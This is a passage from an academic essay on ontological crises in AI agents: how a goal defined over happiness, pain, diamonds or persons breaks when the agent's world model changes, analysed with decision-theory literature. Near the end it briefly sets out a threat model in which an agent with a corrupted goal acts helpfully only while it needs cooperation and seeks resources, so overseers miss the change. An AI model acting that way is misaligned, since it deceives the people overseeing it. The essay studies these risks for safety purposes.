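The philosopher Nikola Grahek took the condition to show that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. Another philosopher, Colin Klein, argues that they have lost a more general concern for their own bodies. Some of them also ignore threats that cause no pain, such as somebody pretending to hit them, which fits his view. On his reading, the pain may be intact and the change is in how the patient relates to it. The evidence is a small number of case reports that depend on what patients say, so it is weaker than the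 evidence from the rats or the colonoscopy trial.

Both readings create a problem for an agent whose goal is to reduce pain. In the old ontology, "in pain" might have a utility of −1 and "not in pain" 0. The patient's state then has a utility of −1 if pain is a sensation, but 0 if pain is something that people mind. A designer who wanted to eliminate a sensation and one who wanted people not to suffer would have written the same utility function.

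### A state with several components

On the least disruptive reading, happiness is a general state with several components. Two people can then be equally happy in different ways, one because she enjoys her life a great deal and the other because he is full of plans. Each detailed description corresponds to only one of the old levels of happiness, though many descriptions can share a level, so the change is a refinement by the four-part test.

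But the backward map has to say how happy someone is when the components disagree. Suppose a person's liking L and wanting W each run from 0 to 10, and her happiness is a weighted average:

h = aL + (1 − a)W

Here a is the weight on liking. If L and W both equal x, then h = x whatever a is. So if the designer has only judged people whose liking and wanting agreed, every weighting fits those judgements perfectly.

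Suppose the agent must now choose between two futures. In future A, people greatly enjoy whatever comes to them but rarely set out to get anything. In future B, people eagerly pursue many things but enjoy them only moderately.

| | Liking | Wanting | Happiness if a = 0.8 | Happiness if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the designer judged to be at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone the designer judged to be at 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
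| People in future A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| People in future B | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The first weighting puts A ahead and the second puts B ahead. The ranking switches at a = 6/11, or about 0.55, and the old utility function doesn't determine which side of that number the designer was on. Happiness could also be the lower of the two components, which would give A a score of 2 and B a score of 4, or the higher, which would give A 9 and B 8. Both rules also reproduce every old judgement. Each rule gives a proper refinement with its own backward map, so two people can agree that the change is a refinement and still want the agent to do opposite things.

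The designer's old judgements may contain more information than this, since people knew about addicts long before they knew about dopamine. Suppose the designer once judged an addict with L = 2 and W = 9 to be at level 3. Then 2a + 9(1 − a) = 3, so a = 6/7, or about 0.86, and future A wins easily. This partly answers the difficulty, since few people would call somebody happy for craving a thing she does not enjoy. But the designer may have been reacting to the addict's debts and poor health. And the judgement settles the weight only if someone can measure the addict's wanting separately from his liking, which nobody could do under the old ontology.

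The choice of weights matters more for a maximizer than it does for people. Suppose the agent needs 2 units of effort to raise somebody's liking by a point and 1 unit to raise wanting by a point. With a = 0.8, each unit of effort adds 0.4 to happiness if it goes to liking and 0.2 if it goes to wanting, so the agent works only on liking until liking reaches 10. With a = 0.3, the figures are 0.15 and 0.7, so the agent starts with wanting, and if its effort runs out before it turns to liking, it has given people something close to an addiction. Neither agent has any reason to make liking and wanting rise together, as they usually do in ordinary life.

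There may also be no correct weights. If some kinds of happiness cannot be converted into others, as *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* allows, then one future is happier than another only if it is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. Neither A nor B meets this condition, so the refined goal would let the agent rank some futures but not others.

### A single state of the brain

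In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. On this identity theory, the sensation and the brain process are a single thing, which people used to know under one description and now know under two. The brain process therefore does not cause or accompany the sensation.

Suppose neuroscientists find that a certain brain state, N, is present whenever someone is happy, and conclude that happiness is N. An agent that already had both concepts could describe four possibilities: happy with N, happy without N, unhappy with N and unhappy without N. Now it keeps only the first and the last. This change is a retraction, because old possibilities such as "happy without N" have no counterpart among the new ones. An agent that had never heard of N would have had only "happy" and "unhappy".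 For that agent, "N" and "not N" are the same two states under new names, so its awareness doesn't change.

The agent keeps the concepts "happy" and "N" but comes to regard two ways of combining them as inconsistent. In the homeopathy case, by contrast, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person's stock of concepts as contracting.

The identity theory leaves the agent with a definite goal. The agent can replace happiness with N, as Yudkowsky's rescue argument replaces heat with the motion of particles. The retraction harms only a goal that favoured a possibility now ruled out, such as the wish for souls to be happy after the body dies.

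The agent still has to find out what N is. Liking, wanting and conscious pleasure seem to depend on partly different processes, and each is present in most happy people. If the agent identifies happiness with the process behind liking, it has set the weight a to 1. So the identity theory does not avoid the problem of weights, and a scientist who announced that happiness was N would have solved that problem by choosing the weights.

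### The same role in different mechanisms

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would say that the agent gave up "happy without N" too soon. Putnam argued against the identity theory that mental states are brain states by noting that an octopus can presumably be in pain, although its brain is built very differently from ours. Happiness might likewise be whatever state results from good events, feels pleasant and makes people want to go on. N plays this role in humans, but something else might play it in an octopus or an upload. On this view, "happy" splits into several ways of being happy, and the change is again a refinement.

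Experiments on rats show that several chemicals can have the same effect. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, in *‘Liking’, ‘wanting’, and learning in reward*, report that opioids and endocannabinoids (the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals) increase "liking" in overlapping parts of the nucleus accumbens. One endocannabinoid more than doubled the rats' pleased reactions to sugar. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, from 2026, maps a second region where an opioid drug and two unrelated substances increase the same reactions. An identity theorist can answer that all these substances act on one circuit, and that N is that circuit's activity. The experiments fit both views. A creature that enjoyed things without any such circuit would be better evidence for functionalism.

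The two views disagree sharply about what an agent should make. Suppose it can either grow a thousand dishes of brain tissue in state N, connected to nothing, or run a thousand contented uploads on computers that contain no N. Let each case of happiness be worth 1:

| What the agent makes | If happiness is N | If happiness is a role |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand dishes of tissue in state N | 1,000 | 0 |
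| A thousand contented uploads | 0 | 1,000 |

An identity theorist who finds the first column absurd can say that happiness is N in a working brain. This excludes the dishes, but it is closer to functionalism, because a working brain is one in which N has its usual causes and effects.

Functionalists have their own difficulty, because different states can fill different parts of the role. In Berridge and Robinson's rats, one state made the rats lick their lips and another should have made them approach food, but only the first still worked, so no state played the whole role. A functionalist has to say how much of the role a state must play to count as happiness, which raises the question of the weights again.

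David Lewis proposed a compromise using two imaginary characters. A Martian has a state that plays the role of pain but consists of fluid filling small cavities in his feet. A madman has the same brain state as other people in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain, so he identified pain with the state that usually plays that role in a creature's own kind. Someone with pain asymbolia is a little like the madman, since she may have the state that makes other people suffer. If she does, she is in pain by Lewis's account, and an agent that used this account to define its goal would work to relieve pain that she does not mind.

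### If nothing in the brain matches the word

Eliminativists think our everyday psychology may be too mistaken to survive in any of these ways. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that people explain each other's behaviour with a theory, which he called folk psychology, and that this theory may be false. He said it explains little about sleep, mental illness or learning and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace its categories rather than find them in the brain, much as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off.

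Churchland was writing mainly about beliefs and desires, so his argument applies more directly to wanting than to pleasure. Daniel Dennett made a more relevant argument, about pain, in 1978. Under the ordinary concept, pain must be awful and people must be right when they say they are in pain. But patients on morphine sometimes say they are still in pain but no longer mind it. Dennett concluded that nothing could satisfy everything we believe about pain.

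If no state in the new ontology is related to happiness, eliminativism implies a more severe retraction than the identity theory does. Every new state maps back to "not happy", so the agent is indifferent between all its plans. But neuroscience has not found this. A person setting off eagerly on a holiday and an addict taking a drug he no longer enjoys may both be in a state of intense "wanting". People used to count the first as happy and the second as unhappy. If the agent's new ontology sorts people by "wanting" and does not distinguish these two cases, that one state maps back to both "happy" and "unhappy", and the change is a reconceptualization.

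A richer ontology would distinguish the two people by their liking, but some of its states could still correspond to two old ones. The addict was happy if judged by his eagerness, but not if judged by his enjoyment. If there was a fact about how happy such a person was, the change is a refinement. Each of his states has one old counterpart, and the agent has to find the right weights. If happiness was nothing more than these signs, and they disagree, the change is a reconceptualization. Both old states are then legitimate counterparts, and no weights are right.

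Defenders of folk psychology reply that people use it every day, usually successfully, to predict what others will do, and that the experiments rely on it too. Robinson and Berridge could conclude that Parkinson's patients enjoy milkshakes normally only because the patients understood a question about liking and gave sensible answers. Researchers also took rats' tongue movements as a sign of pleasure because sweet tastes, which people enjoy, produce similar movements in babies. This is a good reason to doubt that neuroscience will eliminate the concept of liking. The reply is weaker for happiness, which none of these experiments measured. The researchers needed separate words for enjoying, craving and remembering, but could do their work without deciding which of these made anyone happy.

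## Is a change of awareness the right description of these cases?

Sorting the corridor, diamonds, copied persons and happiness cases by kind of awareness change assumes that each agent discovers something it could not take into account before. This may not be true of the most powerful agents. Even if it is true, theories about growing awareness may not help much when an agent's goal has stopped making sense.

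### An agent that starts with every possibility

AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts, so it gives some credence from the start to any world that a computer could simulate. When it learns about protons, it raises its credence in some programs and lowers it in others. This is conditionalization, which doesn't add, split or drop any possibilities.

Similarly, an agent can't leave its original ontology if its designer specified its credences and utility function over the same set of states. If that ontology is rich enough, the agent will model new observations in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic did with nuclear physics; otherwise, its predictions will get worse. In both cases the utility function keeps assigning numbers as before, though they may no longer reflect anything the designer cared about.

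The agent in the corridor is different because it moves to a new ontology for which it has no utilities. But one of de Blanc's open questions suggests a way to remove this difference. A designer could combine uncertainty about which model is correct with uncertainty about the state within it, using a single model, and give utilities to only some of that model's states. The agent's awareness would then never change, and its problem would be that its utility function is undefined on part of a fixed space.

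In that case the trouble starts before any discovery. Suppose the merged model contains all nine squares, four from the short corridor and five from the long one, and the agent gives the long corridor a credence of 0.1. The agent is at the left end and wants to stand in the third square. It can move right twice, or it can go to the right end and take one step back. In the short corridor, both plans end in the third square, which is worth 1. In the long corridor, moving right twice ends in the middle square, while stepping back from the right end leads to the fourth. If these squares have utilities m and n, the two plans are worth

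0.9 + 0.1m and 0.9 + 0.1n

The choice depends only on whether m or n is larger. The agent needs the missing utilities while it is still 90 percent sure that the corridor has four squares.

So the objection is right that a crisis does not require a change of awareness. But the four-part test still applies, because it compares the states that have utilities with those that need them, and both can belong to one model. The middle square of the long corridor corresponds to two squares of the short one whether the agent has just discovered it or has always allowed for it. Only retraction works differently, because an agent that has always allowed for a state never drops it, but only becomes almost certain that it isn't actual. This can be worse for the goal, as when a credence of 0.001 in the old physics determined all the choices of Soares's diamond-making system.

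The designer's awareness can change even if the agent's can't. De Blanc's plan to translate the utility function in advance would require a map for each world AIXI considers, and nobody has thought of all those worlds. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so any agent people build will have to leave out some possibilities.

### Discoveries about possibilities the agent already had

Some discoveries seem to add possibilities but only reveal what follows from the old ones. If it occurs to you for the first time that you might be living in a computer simulation, your awareness has grown. But if you had already thought of this, and an argument now convinces you that your other beliefs make it likely, your possibilities are the same as before. You have changed a credence by reasoning alone, which is a logical update.

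A single line of thought can include both a change of awareness and a logical update. Suppose you have only imagined simulations as games, and you realize that historians might run them to study the past. This refines the possibility that you are simulated. If you then conclude that historians would run many simulations, and become more confident that you are in one, you have made a logical update. Learning Newtonian physics also mixes the two. Most people would never have thought of the law F = ma by themselves, but some could already imagine an object that keeps moving forever after a push in empty space and thought it unlikely.

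Karni and Vierø separate awareness from belief in a related way for discoveries about the world. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in it. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one contributed to the other. Karni and Vierø treat the later discovery as a new link rather than as growing awareness, as they do the discovery about light from a moving flashlight.

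Some of the difficulties with diamonds require only a logical update. An agent that knew only about atoms could work out, without an experiment, that Yudkowsky's definition also counts neopentane and lonsdaleite as diamond. A designer surprised by this has learned something about her definition, and can fix the problem by changing it. Lewis's account implies that there are 1,024 persons when Dave keeps dividing and merging, and a designer surprised by that result also needs only a logical update.

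A logical update can also remove possibilities. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of printing the largest prime number. The agent starts with a state for each number that might be the largest prime, then works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The states in which it could succeed no longer have counterparts, so by the four-part test this is a retraction. The goal is now worthless, although the agent has observed nothing new. The line between awareness growth and logical updating is therefore unclear for an agent that can't see every implication of its beliefs at once. But we can work out what happens to a goal just from how the states have changed, whether an observation or a proof caused the change.

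People can also allow for possibilities they have never thought about. A forecaster may estimate the chance of a regime change from how often such changes have happened. Some of those changes followed natural disasters, so her estimate allows for disasters even if she has never considered them. Utilities can work the same way. If you rate a restaurant by how much you enjoyed your last twenty visits, your rating reflects the noise there even if you have never thought about it. When you do think about it, you refine your possibilities, and the old rating is still right on average, though you can't tell from it how much better a quiet evening is than a loud one.

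### Whether theories of unawareness take ends for granted

An ontological crisis puts an agent's ends in doubt, while most theories of unawareness hold ends fixed. Karni and Vierø do so with an axiom they call invariant risk preferences. If a person prefers one lottery (an assignment of probabilities to consequences) to another, and she already knew all the consequences involved, the axiom requires her to keep that preference after her awareness grows.

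Suppose a person assigns consequences x, w and y utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1. She is then indifferent between getting w for certain and taking a 40 percent chance of y with a 60 percent chance of x. If she discovers a fourth consequence, z, she must remain indifferent between these two options. Her new utility function therefore has to agree with the old one about x, w and y, apart from the choice of zero and unit, but it can assign z any utility. If she discovers a new act or a new link instead, she has no new utility to assign.

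Karni and Vierø do not explain how she arrives at the utility of z. They assume that she can compare any two acts in the expanded space, including acts that may lead to z. An agent in an ontological crisis has no utility for z and cannot rank those acts, so their model in effect describes a person whose crisis is already over. The model also does not allow a consequence to split, yet many of the difficulties with diamonds, persons and happiness arise because something the agent valued turns out to have several forms.

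Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, does allow outcomes to split. He represents each outcome an agent conceives as a set of finer outcomes, which only an outside observer needs to know about. For example, "rich" might cover "very rich" and "moderately rich". From six axioms based on those of the statistician Leonard Savage, he derives rules for revising credences and utilities. The rule for utilities covers only outcomes that the agent conceives both before and after the change. Their new utilities U′ must be related to the old ones by

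U′(x) = aU(x) + b, where a is greater than 0

The rule preserves the agent's preferences among outcomes that stay whole, and among gambles on them. But suppose a jeweller's "diamond" splits into cubic diamond and lonsdaleite, while graphite and charcoal stay whole. The rule applies to graphite and charcoal but leaves the utilities of both kinds of diamond open, so both could be worth less than charcoal.

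When few outcomes remain after the change in awareness, the rule requires very little. In one of Dietrich's examples, outcomes are ranges of numbers between 0 and 100, and the utility of each is its place in the list, counting from the lowest. While the agent has only "below 50" and "50 or more", the utility of "50 or more" is 2. If "below 50" then splits at 10, the utility of "50 or more" becomes 3. The rule allows this because "50 or more" is the only outcome on both lists, and a single number can always be rescaled into another.

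Dietrich also shows that an agent may satisfy his axioms without having any fixed set of utilities. Suppose you are about to win a prize and compare different prizes on three days:

| Day | Prizes you consider | How you compare the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Concert and train tickets | A better seat is worth as much as a better train ticket |
| Tuesday | Train tickets and meals | A better train ticket is worth as much as a better meal |
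| Wednesday | Meals and concert tickets | A better seat is worth twice as much as a better meal |

If each kind of prize has an ordinary and a better version, any two days have exactly two prizes in common. You can rescale one day's utilities to match another's on those two prizes, so you satisfy the rule. But no single scale fits all three days, because Monday and Tuesday together imply that a better seat and a better meal are worth the same, and the third day's utilities conflict with this. So even a rational agent's ends can vary with what it is aware of.

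Dietrich describes a stricter "classical" agent, for whom the utility of an outcome is the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The filmgoer's utility of 6 for a French thriller met this condition if she gave an easy film a credence of two thirds. Dietrich doubts that such agents are realistic, since it is hard to see how someone could value "rich" as if she were thinking of both kinds of wealth when she isn't. The restaurant rating suggests one way, because it is based on an average of your past visits. A designer who writes down a utility for a state that nobody has experienced has no past experiences to average.

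Dietrich's framework also allows reconceptualization, although he does not use the term. If an agent starts sorting people only by "wanting", a single new outcome covers both eager holidaymakers and addicts, so it overlaps both "happy" and "unhappy". None of the old outcomes remains, so Dietrich's rule does not limit the new utilities. An observer who can see the finer outcomes would recommend that the agent use them, which would make the change a refinement, but the agent may not know that they exist.

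### What an agent can learn about its own values

Steele and Stefánsson take up a question about values that they left aside in their book in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022). The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that principles of rational choice give no guidance to someone deciding whether to become a parent, if what matters to her is what parenthood is like and she can learn this only by having a child. Steele and Stefánsson treat her as someone who expects her awareness to grow. It might grow by expansion, if she discovers a kind of tiredness that still lets her function fairly well, or by refinement, if she realizes that her enjoyment depends on how sociable the child is.

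They advise her to adopt the values of a person exactly like her except more aware. If she isn't sure what those values are, she should take an average weighted by her credences. For example, if she has a credence of 0.6 that this person would value parenthood at 10 and 0.4 that they would value it at −5, she should now value it at 6 − 2 = 4.

This averaging works only if she expects her awareness to grow without any other change that would make her less enlightened. She must also expect her credences in the relevant events to stay the same, and not care for its own sake which values she ends up with. The first condition is a problem in an ontological crisis, because an agent whose goal has become corrupted may regard its new values as an improvement. It would have to know which changes were corruption before it could decide which future values to respect. People who disagree about whether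 an upload is Dave would presumably also disagree about which changes were corruption.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, go further and prove that an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. They begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. Each considers only two options, sharing the orange or fighting over it, and thinks them equally good. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Sharing" covers several divisions, and the one that gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is better for both than fighting.

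In the general case, an agent splits its best act, A, into two more specific acts. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities it will give them after reflection, and let q be the share of A's probability that goes to the first. London and Mohseni assume that the current utility of A equals the expected value of qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂, so the agent does not expect reflection to change its overall opinion of A. They call this the Refinement Reflection Principle. They also assume that the agent is unsure what it will find, with a continuous range of possible results, so the chance that u₁ and u₂ are exactly equal is zero. If both acts have some probability,

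max(u₁, u₂) > qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂

The expected value of the right side is what A is worth now. The left side is what the agent gets from the better of the two acts, so the agent expects to gain.

In a simplified example, A is worth 6, the two specific acts have equal shares, and reflection is equally likely to give them utilities of 8 and 4 or 7 and 5. The average is 6 either way, but after reflecting the agent can choose the better act, which is worth 7.5 on average. The theorem assumes that reflecting doesn't lower the agent's utility and that the decision to reflect is not evidence about anything. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement does lower the agent's utility and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue only while the next gain outweighs the loss.

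They also show that an agent with two values and no agreed way to weigh them may be able to refine an act into a version that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on one. In the happiness case, an agent that found such a plan for liking and wanting would not have to choose between the weightings that ranked futures A and B differently. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen, provided the agent had allowed for that possibility.

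The main theorem is about acts the agent can choose between. The arborist can hand over the rind, but a filmgoer who distinguishes easy from difficult French can't choose which the film will have. The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's utilities after reflection, which may differ from the designer's.

Suppose a designer wants only cubic diamond, but her agent values all diamond at 1 and makes 90 percent cubic diamond and 10 percent lonsdaleite, so she gets an average of 0.9 per unit. The agent then reflects, and it is equally likely to come to value cubic diamond at 1.5 and lonsdaleite at 0.5 or the reverse. Each crystal has an expected utility of 1, so the Refinement Reflection Principle holds, and the agent expects its utility to rise from 1 to 1.5. But there is a 50 percent chance that it will make only lonsdaleite, so the designer's expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5. London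 and Mohseni have in mind agents that make their existing commitments more precise. The later utilities are a reasonable measure for those agents, but nobody can assume this in an ontological crisis.

If an outcome with a utility of 1 splits into parts with utilities u₁ and u₂, these accounts differ in what they require:

| Account | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Translated utility | u₁ and u₂ both equal 1 |
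| Karni and Vierø | None, because consequences never split |
| Dietrich, general rule | None |
| Dietrich, classical agent | The weighted average of u₁ and u₂ is 1 |
| London and Mohseni | Before reflection, the agent expects the weighted average to be 1 |

Of these, only the translated utility gives an agent a way to work out u₁ and u₂, and it just copies the old number. The objection about ends is therefore largely correct, and it is a reason not to use these theories to resolve a crisis. We can still borrow their account of how possibilities change, because that account does not depend on their assumptions about preferences.

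### Sorting by what it takes to solve a case

Pärnpuu sorts ontology problems by the tools needed to solve them. He divides the problems of granularity into three groups. The easiest have a bridge law, a rule that connects a category in one model to a category in another, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. Cases of multiple realizability are harder, because one category corresponds to many things in the finer model. For example, pain may depend on different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. The hardest are cases of what philosophers call incommensurability, where the concepts of two theories do not translate into each other.

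One further group of cases concerns context and another contains special cases, and neither is about the level of detail. As an example of context, pointing a finger can be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another, so a robot may have to reconsider its manners when it moves abroad. The special cases include the goal of finding a sister who doesn't exist, and a machine that makes people happy by putting them all on a dopamine drip.

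Pärnpuu does not classify these cases by kind of awareness change, but most of them fit the four-part test. Cases of bridge laws and multiple realizability are usually refinements, and incommensurability is closest to reconceptualization. The pointing finger is a refinement if the robot's states described gestures without mentioning cultures. The missing sister is ordinary learning if the agent already had a state for "no sister". The dopamine drip need not involve any change in the agent's ontology, since the goal was badly stated from the start.

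His scheme therefore covers failures that the four-part test can't detect. It also separates refinements that are easy to translate from those that may need a different rule for each species. But a bridge law doesn't guarantee that a goal survives. Before chemists knew about isotopes, "carbon" had two possible bridge laws, one based on chemical behaviour and one on weight, which classify carbon-14 differently.

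### Does the kind of change predict the damage?

Pärnpuu also reproduces a table in which Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, ranks ontological crises by how dangerous their results are:

| Result of the crisis | Danger |
|---|---|
| The world becomes incomprehensible to the agent | None, but very unlikely |
| The utility function is scrambled, and the agent can't influence its value | Low |
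| The utility function is scrambled, and the agent can influence its value | Very high |
| The old utility function acquires a lot of noise | Maximal |
| The old utility function acquires some noise | High |

The order depends partly on whether people would notice that the goal is wrong. They may be able to detect a completely scrambled goal, but one that resembles the old goal is harder to notice. With only a little noise, some of the designer's precautions may still work.

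Two of these ratings seem too optimistic. An agent with a bizarre goal has a reason to act helpfully for as long as it needs people's cooperation, so people may not notice the change. And an agent that seems unable to influence its utility may not remain inactive. If it cares about nothing but its utility, even a tiny chance that more resources would help gives it a reason to acquire them.

Nobody can place a crisis in Armstrong's table without knowing how the goal turned out. The kind of awareness change would be more useful in advance if it predicted the damage, but each kind includes both harmless and harmful cases:

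| Kind of change | Harmless case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | A neutron star, for an agent that counts bonded carbon atoms | A pit in the corridor, if the agent can't rate it below the worst square |
| Refinement | Carbon-12 and carbon-13, for an agent that makes diamonds | Cubic diamond and lonsdaleite, if the designer wants only cubic diamond |
| Retraction | Homeopathy, for a patient who can take an ordinary drug | God, for a believer whose aims all depended on him |
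| Reconceptualization | Two identical atoms that swap places, for an agent that counts atoms | The present moment in a distant galaxy, for an agent that values only people alive now |

A refinement can be worse than an expansion. The discovery of neutron stars, an expansion, does no harm to a designer who wants cubic diamond. But suppose the old ontology describes each carbon atom only by its number of carbon neighbours, so cubic diamond and lonsdaleite inherit the same utility. If lonsdaleite takes 1 percent fewer resources to make, a maximizer will make only lonsdaleite, and the designer will get no cubic diamond.

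The kind of change is a better guide to how visible the failure will be than to the damage, which depends on how the goal relates to the change. After an expansion, a state has no utility, so a program that checks for missing values can stop and request one from its designer. After a refinement, every state has a utility, and the agent carries on with a goal that looks much like the old one. This puts harmful refinements near the bottom of Armstrong's table, among the crises that people may not notice. But if the program gives every unfamiliar state a utility of zero by default, an expansion will be just as hard to notice. A reconceptualization produces two conflicting numbers, which a program can report to the designer, but de Blanc's method averages them and leaves no sign of the conflict.
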